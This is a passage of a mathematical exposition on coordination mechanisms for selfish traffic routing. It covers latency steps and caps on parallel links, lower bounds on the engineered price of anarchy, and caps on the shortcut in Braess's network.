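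The step still raises total latency at demands between about 7.05 and 10.49. Without intervention, link 1 carries 0.45 more than the optimal flow at every demand from 1 upwards. With the step, it carries 0.45 less than the optimal flow at a demand of about 7.05, so total latency there is the same with or without the step. The increase is greatest just above r*, where total latency is 18.01 with the step and 16.86 without it. At other demands the step lowers total latency or leaves it unchanged, whereas the cap raises it at every demand above 5.

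The jump at r* is unpleasant for the users of link 1. At demand 9.24 their latency is 0.705, and a tiny increase in demand raises it to 1.95. The same increase raises the total latency by about 5%, from 17.13 to 18.01. If demand fluctuated around r*, travel times would be very uneven, which the worst ratio does not measure.

The worst ratio is much more sensitive to x₁, the flow at which link 1 is frozen, than to the demand at which the freeze ends. With x₁ at 0.705, ending the freeze at demand 5 or 20 still gives a worst ratio of only about 1.09. Freezing link 1 at 0.75 instead raises the worst ratio to 1.111, no better than the cap. Freezing it at 0.65 and adjusting r* gives 1.086, so it is safer to set x₁ too low than too high.

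### The guarantee over all networks

The proof of the 1.192 guarantee does not require the two terms to be equal. If q ≤ 96/53, about 1.81, the designer makes no change, because the unmodified ratio (4 + 4q)/(4 + 3q) is at most 1.192. For larger q, the proof takes the largest x₁ that keeps the first term at 1.192, and then the best r* for that x₁. The second term then depends only on q, and Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga show that it never exceeds 1.192.

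That recipe is enough to prove the theorem, but on most networks it makes the higher peak larger than necessary. In the example network it sets x₁ to 0.867, which makes the first peak 1.192 and the second 1.072. Balancing the terms separately for each network gives the values in the last column below.

| Slope ratio q | Worst ratio, no change | Worst ratio, cap | Worst ratio, best step |
|---|---|---|---|
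| 2.1 | 1.204 | 1.476 | 1.192 |
| 3 | 1.231 | 1.333 | 1.178 |
| 4 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.153 |
| 9 | 1.290 | 1.111 | 1.083 |
| 20 | 1.313 | 1.050 | 1.040 |
| 100 | 1.329 | 1.010 | 1.008 |

The network with q near 2.1 determines the guarantee, and there the step lowers the worst ratio only slightly, from 1.204 to 1.192. The gain over the unmodified network increases with q, because freezing link 1 does little harm when link 2 can absorb a lot of traffic. At q = 100, the step removes nearly all the loss, but a simple cap does almost as well. The step's advantage over the better of the two alternatives is largest at moderate q. At q = 4, it reaches 1.153, while the cap and the unmodified network both give 1.25.

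No step helps when q is at most (√17 − 1)/2, about 1.56. The best r* in the formula would then be 1 or less, and a freeze that ends so early leaves the second peak at least as high as the unmodified ratio. Between 1.56 and 1.81 a step helps only slightly, so the proof can ignore this range. At q = 96/53, about 1.81, it lowers the worst ratio from 1.192 to 1.189.

The step also works better than the cap when link 1 has a fixed travel time. In the network with latencies 1 + x and 2 + x/5, the rule for the cap raised the worst ratio from 1.12 to 1.2. A step that freezes link 1 at 0.8 until demand reaches 4.56 lowers it to 1.08. These two values are close to the balanced ones for q = 5 without a fixed travel time.

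### Leaving the rise in place

The step described so far vanishes once link 1 carries x₂. The permanent step of Wang and colleagues has the same guarantee of 1.192.

The example network shows why this is possible. Suppose link 1 has a fixed surcharge of 1.243 whenever its flow exceeds 0.705. Up to r* the equilibrium is the same as with the temporary step, and the second peak is still 1.083. Above r* the ratio falls slowly, because the surcharge matters less as congestion accounts for more of each trip's delay. The ratio is about 1.047 at demand 20 and 1.012 at demand 100, compared with 1.004 and 1.0002 for the temporary step. On this network, removing the rise reduces the delay at every demand above r* but does not improve the guarantee.

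### Why no mechanism does much better

The lower bound uses the same two terms, but derives them for an arbitrary mechanism instead of a step. Take latencies x and 1 + x/q with q between 2 and 4. A mechanism is any pair of non-decreasing functions ℓ̂₁ and ℓ̂₂, nowhere below the originals, for which an equilibrium exists at every demand. The proof reads two numbers off the mechanism:

- x₁ is the flow on link 1 in an equilibrium at demand 1.
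- r* is the lowest demand above which some equilibrium puts more than x₁ on link 1.

For the step, these are the x₁ and r* already defined.

In the first of three easy cases, link 1 has latency at least 1 at flow x₁. Every user then has latency at least 1 at demand 1, so the mechanism does no better there than the unmodified network. Its ratio is at least 1.2 because q ≥ 2.

If r* ≤ 1, the users of link 2 at demand 1 have latency at least 1 and do not switch, so link 1 must have latency at least 1 at any flow between x₁ and 1. An equilibrium that puts more than x₁ on link 1 at a demand of at most 1 therefore gives every user latency at least 1, and the ratio is again at least 1.2.

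If link 1 never carries more than x₁, so that r* is infinite, the ratio tends to at least 1 + 1/q, which is at least 1.25 for q ≤ 4.

In the remaining case, link 1 has a latency below 1 at flow x₁, and r* is finite and above 1. The first inequality comes from looking at demand x₁. If everyone takes link 1, nobody wants to leave, because link 2 has latency at least 1. This is an equilibrium with cost at least x₁², so

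ePoA ≥ x₁² / C_opt(x₁).

The second inequality comes from demands close to r*. Just below r*, link 1 carries at most x₁, so link 2 carries almost r* − x₁ or more, and its latency is at least about ℓ₂(r* − x₁). Since its users do not switch, link 1 must be at least that slow at every flow between x₁ and r*. Just above r*, some equilibrium puts more than x₁ on link 1, and its users then have a latency of at least ℓ₂(r* − x₁). If the users of link 2 do too, the cost is at least ℓ₂(r* − x₁) · r*, and

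ePoA ≥ ℓ₂(r* − x₁) · r* / C_opt(r*).

The rest of the proof shows that the users of link 2 cannot have a shorter trip. If link 1 alone carries r* or more, the ratio is at least 1.2. If link 2 still carries r* − x₁, its original latency is already high enough.

If the equilibria just above r* put different amounts of traffic on link 2, we can compare two of them. In the one with less traffic on link 2, the users of link 1 have a latency of at least ℓ₂(r* − x₁) but do not switch to link 2. Link 2 must therefore have at least that latency at any higher flow, including its flow in the other equilibrium. In that equilibrium, both links are slow enough for the inequality to hold.

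One possibility remains: every equilibrium just above r* puts the same amount y₀ on link 2, and y₀ is less than r* − x₁. The traffic on link 2 would then drop suddenly as demand passes r*. To rule this out, take a demand r slightly below r*, halfway between x₁ + y₀ and r*. Putting y₀ on link 2 and the rest on link 1 cannot be an equilibrium, since link 1 would carry more than x₁. So some users must gain by switching:

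- Suppose users of link 2 gain, because link 1 has a lower latency at some higher flow than link 2 has at y₀. The actual equilibrium at demand r puts more than y₀ on link 2, where the latency is at least as high, and its users do not switch to link 1. This is a contradiction.
- Suppose users of link 1 gain, because link 2 has a lower latency at some flow above y₀. In the equilibrium just above r*, link 2 also carries y₀ and link 1 carries even more traffic, so link 1 is at least as slow, yet its users do not switch. This is a contradiction too.

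Both contradictions rely on latencies that do not fall as flow rises.

Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga then set q = 2.1. The first term is below 1.191 only if x₁ is below about 0.974. For any such x₁, the second term is at least 1.192, even with the best r*, so no mechanism in the class can keep both terms below 1.191. The two terms are equal at x₁ ≈ 0.976, where both are about 1.19195, so the true value is very near the upper end of the interval from 1.191 to 1.192.

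The argument also applies when q > 4, since only the case of an infinite r* used q ≤ 4. In the example network, the three easy cases give ratios of at least 1.290 or 1.111, both worse than the step's 1.083. No mechanism in this class can therefore do better than the step on that network.

### What the lower bound assumes

The bound covers only deterministic mechanisms, because the proof finds the bad demands by inspecting the modified latencies. It does not apply if the designer draws the thresholds at random and the adversary does not know the outcome. Randomizing could spread the peaks over different demands and might lower the expected ratio at each of them.

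The second assumption, that an equilibrium exists at every demand, is mild, because without an equilibrium we have no prediction of what users will do. The bound holds for user equilibrium and for the stricter definition that considers small groups of users moving together.

Monotonicity is the assumption most open to challenge. If the latency of link 1 could fall again at a higher flow, a block of traffic might leave link 2 all at once, which the last step of the proof rules out. In 2012, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga left open whether a similar bound holds for non-monotone mechanisms under user equilibrium.

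No later work appears to have settled the question. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) describe the two-link result as tight, but their definition of a coordination mechanism requires strictly increasing latencies. The thresholds that Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) use in general networks also produce non-decreasing latencies. A road whose travel time drops as it gets busier would be odd to build, so the restriction matters little in practice. But 1.191 is a proven limit only for mechanisms whose latencies never fall as flow rises.

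## Many parallel links frozen in stages

The cap for two links extends to any number k of parallel links. Whenever a link is much less sensitive to traffic than all the links below it combined, the designer freezes those lower links early, and new traffic goes to the higher ones. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga prove that, with suitable parameters, this keeps the engineered price of anarchy strictly below 4/3 for every k when latencies are affine. The proven margin below 4/3 is tiny for three links and shrinks towards zero as k grows.

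### The mechanism

Link i has latency a_i·x + b_i and efficiency λ_i = 1/a_i. The links are numbered so that b₁ < b₂ < … < b_k. This strict ordering loses no generality, because two links with the same constant term behave like a single link whose efficiency is the sum of theirs. Λ_j is the combined efficiency of links 1 to j.

Without intervention, users start to take link j once all lower links have reached latency b_j. Link i then carries (b_j − b_i)·λ_i, so this happens at demand

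r_j = Σ_{i<j} (b_j − b_i)·λ_i.

The optimal flow starts to use link j at half that demand, as with two links. The designer then proceeds as follows.

1. Fix cut-offs R₁, …, R_{k−1}, one for each link except the top one.
2. Go up from link 2 and look for the first link j + 1 whose efficiency exceeds R_j·Λ_j. This link is super-efficient.
3. If there is none, leave all latencies as they are and stop.
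4. Otherwise, work out the equilibrium at demand r_{j+1}/2, where the optimal flow starts to use link j + 1. Cap each of the links 1 to j at the flow it carries in that equilibrium.
5. Treat links j + 1 to k as a network of their own and go back to step 2.

The top link never gets a cap, so there is always room for the whole demand.

### Three links

With a third link, the example network has latencies x, 1 + x/9 and 2 + x/90, and efficiencies 1, 9 and 90. Users start using link 2 at demand 1 and link 3 at demand 11, while the optimal flow starts using them at demands 0.5 and 5.5.

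Suppose both cut-offs are 4. Link 1 then gets its cap of 0.5, as it did without link 3. Links 2 and 3 form their own network, in which link 3 is super-efficient because 90 > 4 · 9. If these two links were alone, users would start to take link 3 once link 2 carried 9, so link 2 gets a cap of half that, 4.5. Traffic fills link 1 until total demand reaches 0.5, then link 2 until it reaches 5, and any further traffic takes link 3.

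Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga describe the later freezes slightly differently from their proof. In their description, link 2 freezes when the optimal flow of the whole network starts to use link 3, at demand 5.5, which would cap link 2 at 5. In the proof, they treat the upper links as a separate network, as in step 5. The worst ratio in this example is the same either way.

Now suppose the cut-offs are 31 for link 1 and 4 for link 2. Link 2 is no longer super-efficient, but link 3 is, since 90 > 4 · 10. Links 1 and 2 share the traffic as they would without intervention up to demand 5.5, when their flows freeze at 1.45 and 4.05.

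| Demand r | Optimal cost | Ratio, no change | Ratio, cut-offs 4 and 4 | Ratio, cut-offs 31 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 1.290 | 1.004 | 1.290 |
| 2 | 1.975 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.114 |
| 5.5 | 7.75 | 1.029 | 1.033 | 1.029 |
| 11 | 19.05 | 1.155 | 1.018 | 1.014 |
| 50 | 116.55 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 286.05 | 1.010 | 1.039 | 1.035 |
| 1,000 | 11,887.05 | 1.0002 | 1.093 | 1.092 |

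Without caps, the ratio has one peak at demand 1 and a lower one at demand 11, where users start to take link 3. With both cut-offs at 4, the caps flatten both peaks, and the ratio never exceeds 10/9, which it approaches at very high demand. Above demand 50, the ratio is higher with the caps than without them.

With cut-offs of 31 and 4, the peak at demand 1 remains, so the worst ratio is 1.290, the same as in the unmodified network. Yet the proof that covers all three-link networks uses these cut-offs. For cut-offs of 4 and 4, the general argument guarantees only 1.95, worse than the 4/3 for an unmodified network.

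### Networks without a super-efficient link

If no link is super-efficient, the mechanism changes nothing, so the proof has to show that the unmodified network stays below 4/3. It sharpens the short argument for the 4/3 bound. There, the loss on link i reaches its maximum, a quarter of a_i·f_i², only if the Nash flow f_i is exactly twice the optimal flow f*_i. Suppose instead that f_i ≤ μ·f*_i on every link, for some μ between 1 and 2. The quarter then becomes (μ − 1)/μ², and

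PoA ≤ μ²/(μ² − μ + 1).

To find such a μ, let L be the common latency of the links used at equilibrium, and M the common marginal cost of the links used by the optimal flow for the same demand. Link i then carries λ_i·(L − b_i) at equilibrium and λ_i·(M − b_i)/2 in the optimal flow. Since the totals are equal, any excess of the Nash flow over the optimal flow on links 1 to i equals its shortfall on the remaining links.

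- On each link g up to i, the excess is at least λ_g·(2L − M − b_i)/2.
- On each link g above i, the shortfall is at most λ_g·(M − L)/2.

If the optimal flow uses h links, it follows that Λ_i·(2L − M − b_i) ≤ (Λ_h − Λ_i)·(M − L). Rearranging gives

f_i/f*_i ≤ 2Λ_h/(Λ_h + Λ_i).

The right-hand side is close to 2 only if links 1 to i have a tiny part of the combined efficiency. Without super-efficient links this cannot happen, because each new link multiplies the combined efficiency by at most 1 + R_i. Let P be the product of all the factors 1 + R_i. Then Λ_h is at most P·Λ_i, so μ = 2P/(P + 1) works for every link, and

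PoA ≤ 4P²/(3P² + 1).

This is 4/(9P² + 3) less than 4/3. The bound is loose even for two links. With R = 4, it gives 1.316, while the true worst ratio is 1.25.

### Networks with a super-efficient link

Let j + 1 be the first super-efficient link. Up to demand r_{j+1}/2, both the optimal flow and the mechanism use only links 1 to j. None of these is super-efficient, so the bound just proved applies to them, with P taken over R₁ to R_{j−1}. Let B be the value of this bound.

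Above that demand, the mechanism sends all additional traffic to the upper links. The optimal flow keeps marginal costs equal, so it divides additional traffic in proportion to the efficiencies of the links in use. The lower links receive less than 1/(1 + R_j) of the additional traffic, because link j + 1 is more than R_j times as efficient as the lower links combined. The upper links therefore carry at most 1 + 1/R_j times as much traffic under the mechanism as in the optimal flow.

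Multiplying the flow on an affine link by a factor t ≥ 1 multiplies its latency by at most t as well, so its total latency grows by at most t². If the extra traffic were spread over the upper links in the optimal proportions, these links would cost at most (1 + 1/R_j)² times what they cost in the optimal flow. Users do not spread optimally, but the mechanism's own guarantee for the upper links limits that loss. The frozen links cost at most B times what they cost in the optimal flow, which puts at least as much traffic on them. Together,

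ePoA(R₁, …, R_{k−1}) ≤ max{ B, (1 + 1/R_j)² · ePoA(R_{j+1}, …, R_{k−1}) }.

A large R_j makes the second term small, since the optimal flow would then send little additional traffic over the lower links. But it also enlarges P for every network in which link j + 1 is not super-efficient, which pushes the first bound towards 4/3.

The proof resolves the conflict by choosing the cut-offs from the top down. B is below 4/3 for any finite cut-offs, so only the second term could reach 4/3. The argument starts from a single link, which has ratio 1. If the guarantee for the links above j is below 4/3, a large enough R_j keeps the product of that guarantee and (1 + 1/R_j)² below 4/3. Choosing from the bottom up would not work, because how large R₁ must be depends on how close the guarantee for the upper links is to 4/3.

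### How small the margin becomes

For three links, take R₂ = 4, which gives the two-link guarantee of 5/4 for links 2 and 3. If link 2 is super-efficient, the second term is (1 + 1/R₁)² · 5/4. It stays below 4/3 only if R₁ is above 30.5, so let R₁ = 31. Then P = 32 · 5 = 160, and the bound for networks without a super-efficient link is

4 · 160²/(3 · 160² + 1) = 102,400/76,801 ≈ 1.333316.

This is below 4/3 by 0.000017, or about 2 parts in 100,000.

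If only link 3 is super-efficient, R₂ = 4 is still safe, although the general recurrence gives a bound of (1 + 1/4)² ≈ 1.56, which is above 4/3. The upper network is then a single link, so the formula for total latency from the two-link proof applies directly. With z units of traffic beyond demand r₃/2, the mechanism adds b₃·z + z²/λ₃ to the total latency and the optimal flow adds b₃·z + z²/Λ₃. The ratio of these is at most 1 + 1/R₂ = 5/4, which is below 4/3.

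The same calculation for a fourth link requires a cut-off above 153,600.

| Links | Cut-offs, top to bottom | Distance of the proved bound from 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 4, 31 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 4, 31, 153,601 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

From three links on, each additional link shrinks the margin to about a seventh of its own cube.

Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga do not work out the case of three links, but they give a variant for the top two, with a cut-off of 7. Their preprint gives the resulting bound as 64/65 of 4/3, but this is a misprint. The formula gives 4 · 64/(3 · 64 + 1) = 256/193, which is 192/193 of 4/3, so the true margin below 4/3 is about a third of the printed one. With 256/193 as the starting bound, R₁ would have to be at least 385, and the margin for three links would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

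### How much of the weakness is real

The mechanism's weakness is real, although the proof exaggerates it. Suppose the cut-offs are again 31 and 4, and three links have efficiencies 1, 31 and 128, with b₁ = 0 and b₂ and b₃ both almost exactly 1. Neither link 2 nor link 3 is super-efficient, since 31 is not above 31 · 1 and 128 is not above 4 · 32, so the mechanism does nothing. But links 2 and 3 act almost like a single link with efficiency 159, and at demand 1 the ratio is (4 + 4 · 159)/(4 + 3 · 159) = 640/481, about 1.3306.

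With these cut-offs, the true worst ratio over all three-link networks is between 1.3306 and 1.3333. The true margin below 4/3 may be up to 160 times the proved one, but it is less than 0.003.

No choice of cut-offs avoids the problem when there are many links. Links of this kind give a ratio of 4P/(3P + 1), which is below 4/3 by 4/(9P + 3). Small cut-offs would keep P small, but a cut-off below 3 allows a network in which the cap itself raises total latency by more than a third at high demand. Each factor 1 + R_i must therefore be at least 4, which makes P at least 4^{k−1}. With ten links, the mechanism improves on 4/3 by at most 0.000002.

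Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga were aware of networks like this one. The test compares each link only with those below it, so several moderately efficient links can together do as much harm as one super-efficient link without triggering the test. They suggest a stricter definition of harmless networks, or finite steps in place of caps.

The theorem's cut-offs are meant to cover every network. For a single known network, the designer can instead compute the worst ratio for several sets of cut-offs and keep the best one. In the three-link example, this means choosing 4 and 4 over 31 and 4.

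### Step surcharges around each peak

In 2016, Wang and colleagues proposed a different scheme for parallel links with affine latencies. They call the added cost a tax but count it in the total cost, so the scheme is effectively a coordination mechanism. It freezes lower links only for a short range of demands around r_j, where the ratio peaks, rather than permanently from r_j/2 onwards.

The scheme changes nothing at peaks no higher than a threshold T. For each higher peak, at demand r_j, it adds the same surcharge to every link below link j once demand reaches α·r_j, just before the peak. The surcharge equals the latency of the upper links at the end of the freeze minus the latency of the lower links at its start, so the flows on the lower links stay frozen until demand reaches β·r_j. The surcharge remains after that, like the permanent step on two links.

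How well this works depends on how far apart the peaks are. Let ε be the smallest ratio r_j/r_{j−1} of successive starting demands, minus 1, and set ε to 1 if it would be larger. With T = 4/3 − (ε/3)³, α = 1 − 2(ε/3)³ and β = 1 + 3(ε/3)³, Wang and colleagues prove

ePoA < 4/3 − ε³/81.

This bound does not depend on the number of links. If each starting demand is at least twice the previous one, then ε = 1 and the worst ratio is below 1.321. The freeze then lasts only from 0.93·r_j to 1.11·r_j.

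Permanent surcharges do little harm, even after demand has passed several peaks, because a high peak occurs only where the new link is far more efficient than all the lower links combined. For ε = 1, a peak above T requires link j to multiply the combined efficiency by more than 11.6. After the freeze, a surcharge on the lower links raises everyone's travel time by only a fraction of the surcharge, equal to those links' share of the combined efficiency. That share is below 9% here, and the surcharges raise the total cost by at most about 1.5%.

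The guarantee weakens quickly when the peaks are close together, because the range of demands for one freeze must end before the next begins. If some starting demand is only 10% above the previous one, ε is 0.1 and the bound is 0.000012 below 4/3, a smaller margin than the one proved for the freezing mechanism on three links.

The scheme can also be too cautious. In the network with latencies x, 1 + x/9 and 2 + x/90, the starting demands are 1 and 11, so ε = 1 and T = 1.296. The peaks, 1.290 and 1.155, are both below T, so the scheme imposes no surcharge and the worst ratio stays at 1.290. Caps with cut-offs of 4 and 4 reduce it to 1.111.

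Wang and colleagues give another construction for very close peaks. It applies when the starting demands fall into groups, with demands in the same group differing by at most 5% and demands in different groups by at least a factor of 20. They have in mind a city whose freeways form one group and local roads another.

The designer first raises every constant term in a group to the group's highest, so that the group acts as a single link. This raises the optimal cost by at most 5%. The peaks on the simplified network are far apart, so the freezes can be much longer. For example, where a group multiplies the combined efficiency by 11 or more, the lower links stay frozen from 0.83 to 1.9 times the starting demand. The ratio on the simplified network is then at most 1.22, and the total guarantee is 1.22 · 1.05 = 1.281.

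Grouping handles the network on which the freezing mechanism failed. The links with efficiencies 31 and 128 have nearly the same starting demand, so grouping merges them into one. This replaces the ratio of 1.3306 with a guarantee of 1.281.

As written, the surcharge formula depends on the total flow in the network, which the rules for coordination mechanisms forbid. But the paper's cost formula adds no surcharge for users of the frozen links during the freeze, which is only possible if each link's surcharge starts when its own flow rises above the frozen level. With this reading, the scheme is a local rule, because each surcharge depends only on its own link's flow.

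### Is there one bound for any number of links?

Neither construction gives one bound below 4/3 that holds for all parallel-link networks. Mehlhorn listed finding such a bound as an open problem in his 2010 lecture. He noted that the guarantee c_k for k links tends to 4/3 and asked for a construction with c_k ≤ c < 4/3 for all k. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga repeat the question in their preprint but ask for a bound of the form 4/5 − α. This must be a misprint for 4/3 − α, since the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is never below 1.

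Wang and colleagues' two results cover starting demands that are far apart and starting demands in tight, widely separated groups. Their results do not cover networks such as a long chain of links in which each starting demand is 10% above the last, because the peaks are too close for separate freezes and the chain is too long to treat as one group. They ended their 2016 paper by asking whether some bound below 4/3 holds regardless of both the spacing and the number of links, and suggested combining the two methods.

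The question still appears to be open. In July 2025, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues credited the 2016 work with "comparable improvements using alternative tax schemes" and turned to mechanisms that use a demand forecast. Their October 2026 paper on general networks, *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, cites no newer forecast-free result for parallel links and mentions no uniform bound. The two-link lower bound of 1.191 also applies to larger networks, because adding links too slow for anyone to use doesn't help the designer. So the best uniform guarantee for parallel links with affine latencies is between 1.191 and 4/3.

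## A cap on the shortcut in Braess's network

Routes share links in most real networks, unlike on parallel links, so a designer who slows one link also changes the traffic on others. The smallest network in which this matters is the one Dietrich Braess used in 1968 to show that adding a road can make every trip longer. In this network, a cap on one link lowers the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost from 4/3 to about 1.08. The figures for caps in this section come from a worked example for this network, not a published theorem, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for general networks.

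### Equilibrium and optimum

Two outer routes lead from source to destination, each with one link of latency x and one of constant latency 1. The x link comes first on the upper route and second on the lower route. A shortcut with latency 0 leads from the end of the upper x link to the start of the lower x link, so the route through the shortcut uses both x links and neither constant link.

Let r be the demand and z the flow on the shortcut. In the optimal flow and at equilibrium, the two outer routes share the remaining traffic equally. Each x link then carries (r + z)/2 and each constant link (r − z)/2, so the total latency is

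T(z) = (r + z)²/2 + r − z.

This is smallest at z = 1 − r, and any other z increases it by (z − (1 − r))²/2. Since z must lie between 0 and r, the optimal flow puts everyone on the shortcut up to demand 1/2, then uses it less as demand rises, and leaves it unused from demand 1 onwards.

A selfish user prefers the shortcut route while the x links carry less than 1, because an x link then takes less time than a constant link. The Nash flow therefore starts to leave the shortcut only when demand reaches 1, and stops using it only when demand reaches 2.

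| Demand r | Optimal shortcut flow | Optimal cost | Nash shortcut flow | Nash cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | r | 2r² | r | 2r² |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1 − r | 2r − 1/2 | r | 2r² |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | r²/2 + r | 2 − r | 2r |
| above 2 | 0 | r²/2 + r | 0 | r²/2 + r |

At demand 1, all users take the shortcut route and each trip lasts 2, for a total of 2. If half of them took each outer route, each trip would last 3/2. The ratio between the two, 4/3, is the highest for this network at any demand, and Pigou's network has the same worst ratio.

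### Removing the shortcut

Without the shortcut, the equilibrium at demand 1 is the optimal flow. Mehlhorn adds a real example. After Stuttgart invested in its road network in 1969, congestion did not ease until the city closed a section of newly built road.

Removal works at every demand from 1 upwards, because the optimal flow does not use the shortcut there. At low demand it does harm. Every trip then takes at least 1, while a user of the shortcut route would need only 2r. For demands up to 1/2 the ratio to the optimum is

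(r²/2 + r)/(2r²) = 1/4 + 1/(2r),

which is 1.25 at demand 1/2, 5.25 at demand 0.1 and grows without bound as demand goes to 0. This is the network that Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati had in mind in their 2004 warning about removing links.

The network has the same total latency with and without the shortcut when demand is 2/3. A designer who knows that demand never falls below 1 should remove the link. If demand is sometimes low and sometimes high, the designer needs something between removing the link and leaving its flow unrestricted.

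### Capping the shortcut

Suppose the designer caps the shortcut at a flow c of at most 1. When demand is at most c, everyone takes the shortcut route and the cap has no effect. When demand exceeds c, the shortcut's flow stays at c, and the additional users split equally between the outer routes because they can switch freely between them. There is no other equilibrium, because users of the outer routes would move to the shortcut if it were below its cap and the x links carried less than 1.

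The total latency is now T(c) = (r + c)²/2 + r − c until demand reaches 2 − c, at which point each x link carries 1. From that demand on, the Nash flow of the unmodified network puts at most c on the shortcut, so the cap no longer binds.

Unlike the cap on one of two parallel links, a cap on the shortcut does no harm in heavy traffic, because the shortcut is useless then.

A finite jump in the shortcut's latency is enough to enforce the cap. When the shortcut fills, a trip takes 1 + c over an outer route and 2c over the shortcut route, so a latency that jumps from 0 to 1 − c once the flow exceeds c keeps further users away. As demand grows, the x links slow down and the shortcut route's advantage shrinks, so the same jump remains sufficient.

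### Where to set the cap

Mehlhorn suggests a cap of c = 2/3 on a slide, without a derivation. The number is probably the demand at which removing the shortcut leaves the equilibrium travel time unchanged. The table compares this cap with a lower one.

| Demand r | No change | Shortcut removed | Cap at 2/3 | Cap at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.500 | 1 | 1.078 |
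| 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.031 | 1.087 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1 | 1.148 | 1.030 |
| 1.33 | 1.200 | 1 | 1.200 | 1.065 |
| 1.7 | 1.081 | 1 | 1.081 | 1.081 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With any cap, the ratio has a peak at demand 2 − c, where the shortcut still carries c although the optimal flow has left it. There everyone's trip takes 2, and the ratio is

2r/(r²/2 + r) = 4/(r + 2) = 4/(4 − c).

For c = 2/3 this gives 1.2, at demand 4/3. Lower caps reduce this peak, but a cap below 1/2 creates another one at low demand, because it forces some users onto the outer routes while the optimal flow would still send everyone over the shortcut. That peak occurs at demand c(2 − c)/(1 + c), and its height is

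(1 + 4c)/(4c(2 − c)).

| Cap c | Peak at low demand | Peak at demand 2 − c | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.842 | 1.026 | 1.842 |
| 0.2 | 1.250 | 1.053 | 1.250 |
| 0.298 | 1.080 | 1.080 | 1.080 |
| 0.4 | 1.016 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.143 | 1.143 |
| 2/3 | none | 1.200 | 1.200 |

The peaks are equal when 12c² − 17c + 4 = 0, so the best cap is (17 − √97)/24, about 0.298. A cap 0.1 too high raises the worst ratio by about 0.03, while one 0.1 too low raises it by about 0.17. As c goes to 0, the cap approaches removing the shortcut, and the worst ratio goes to infinity.

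The best cap raises total latency at demands between about 0.30 and 0.57. At demand 0.39, a quarter of users no longer fit on the shortcut, and their trips take 1.34 instead of 0.78. But at demand 1, the cap shortens every trip, from 2 to 1.30 over the shortcut and to 1.65 over the outer routes.

A more cautious designer might want a cap that doesn't increase total latency at any demand. Every cap of 1/2 or more meets this condition. Such a cap binds only at demands where the Nash flow has too much traffic on the shortcut, and it never pushes the shortcut flow as far below the optimum as the Nash flow was above it. The best of these caps is 1/2, with a worst ratio of 8/7, about 1.143. It dominates Mehlhorn's cap of 2/3, which also never increases total latency but leaves more traffic on the shortcut.

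The calculation covers only caps on the shortcut. A designer could also modify the other four links, so 1.08 may not be the best possible ratio for Braess's network.

### Continuous modifications

Continuous modifications never help on parallel links, but in Braess's network the constant charge of 1/2 on the shortcut that Cole and colleagues describe helps at demand 1. It is still a poor coordination mechanism, because if the shortcut always takes time τ, the ratio at low demand r is 1 + τ/(2r). For every τ > 0, this is unbounded as r approaches 0, as it is when the shortcut is removed. In the 2009 version of their paper, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati remark that constant taxes are "very limited" when the amount of traffic is unknown.

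A latency that starts at 0 and rises with flow avoids this problem. Suppose the shortcut takes time g(x) at flow x, where g is continuous and non-decreasing. Everyone takes the shortcut route until the demand r₀ at which r₀ + g(r₀) = 1, when the outer routes become equally quick. Every trip then takes 1 + r₀, so the total latency is r₀(1 + r₀). If r₀ is at most 1/2, this is at least 1.5 times the optimum. Otherwise the ratio is

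r₀(1 + r₀)/(2r₀ − 1/2),

which is smallest at r₀ = (1 + √5)/4, about 0.809, where it equals (3 + √5)/4, about 1.309. The latency g(x) = 0.236x reaches this value, and its ratio at all other demands is lower.

A continuous modification of the shortcut can lower this network's price of anarchy only from 1.333 to 1.309, compared with 1.08 for a cap. A continuous latency delays the shortcut's users by enough to cancel its advantage, and this delay counts toward the total travel time, whereas a cap lets them keep their quick trip.

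### How far the continuity result extends

Continuous modifications are also useless on some networks other than parallel links. A series-parallel network is built from single links by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Braess's network is the simplest network that cannot be built this way. Milchtaich (2006) showed that, with a common origin and destination, raising the cost curves can lower equilibrium costs only in networks that are not series-parallel.

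The reason is a generalisation of the argument for parallel links. Let f be the original Nash flow and f̂ the equilibrium after a continuous modification, both at demand r. On a series-parallel network there is always a path on which every link carries some of f̂ and at least as much flow under f̂ as under f. One can find it by working down through the construction:

- Where two parts lie side by side, at least one of them carries traffic under f̂ and no less than under f, because the totals are equal. The path goes through that part.
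- Where two parts lie end to end, all the traffic passes through both, and the path is a path through one followed by a path through the other.

Every link on this path is at least as slow as before, and a path whose links all carry traffic is a quickest path at equilibrium. So every trip takes at least as long as before.

In Braess's network no such path exists. At demand 1, removing the shortcut or charging 1/2 for it raises the flow on each outer route from 0 to 1/2. The x link on that route then carries 1/2 instead of 1, so the route becomes faster even though more people use it.

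### Why the parallel-link guarantees do not carry over

Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga say that the restriction to parallel links is crucial for their proof that caps keep the ratio below 4/3. They leave general networks, or at least series-parallel ones, as a major open problem. Several facts that the proof uses do not hold in Braess's network.

On parallel links, the optimal flow on each link never falls as demand grows, so a designer can freeze a link at the right moment and know that its optimal flow will not later drop below the frozen level. In Braess's network, however, the optimal flow on the shortcut rises to 1/2 and then falls back to 0. A flow of 0.3 on the shortcut is optimal both at demand 0.3, where it is all the traffic, and at demand 0.7. A local rule depends only on the link's own flow, so it cannot treat these two cases differently.

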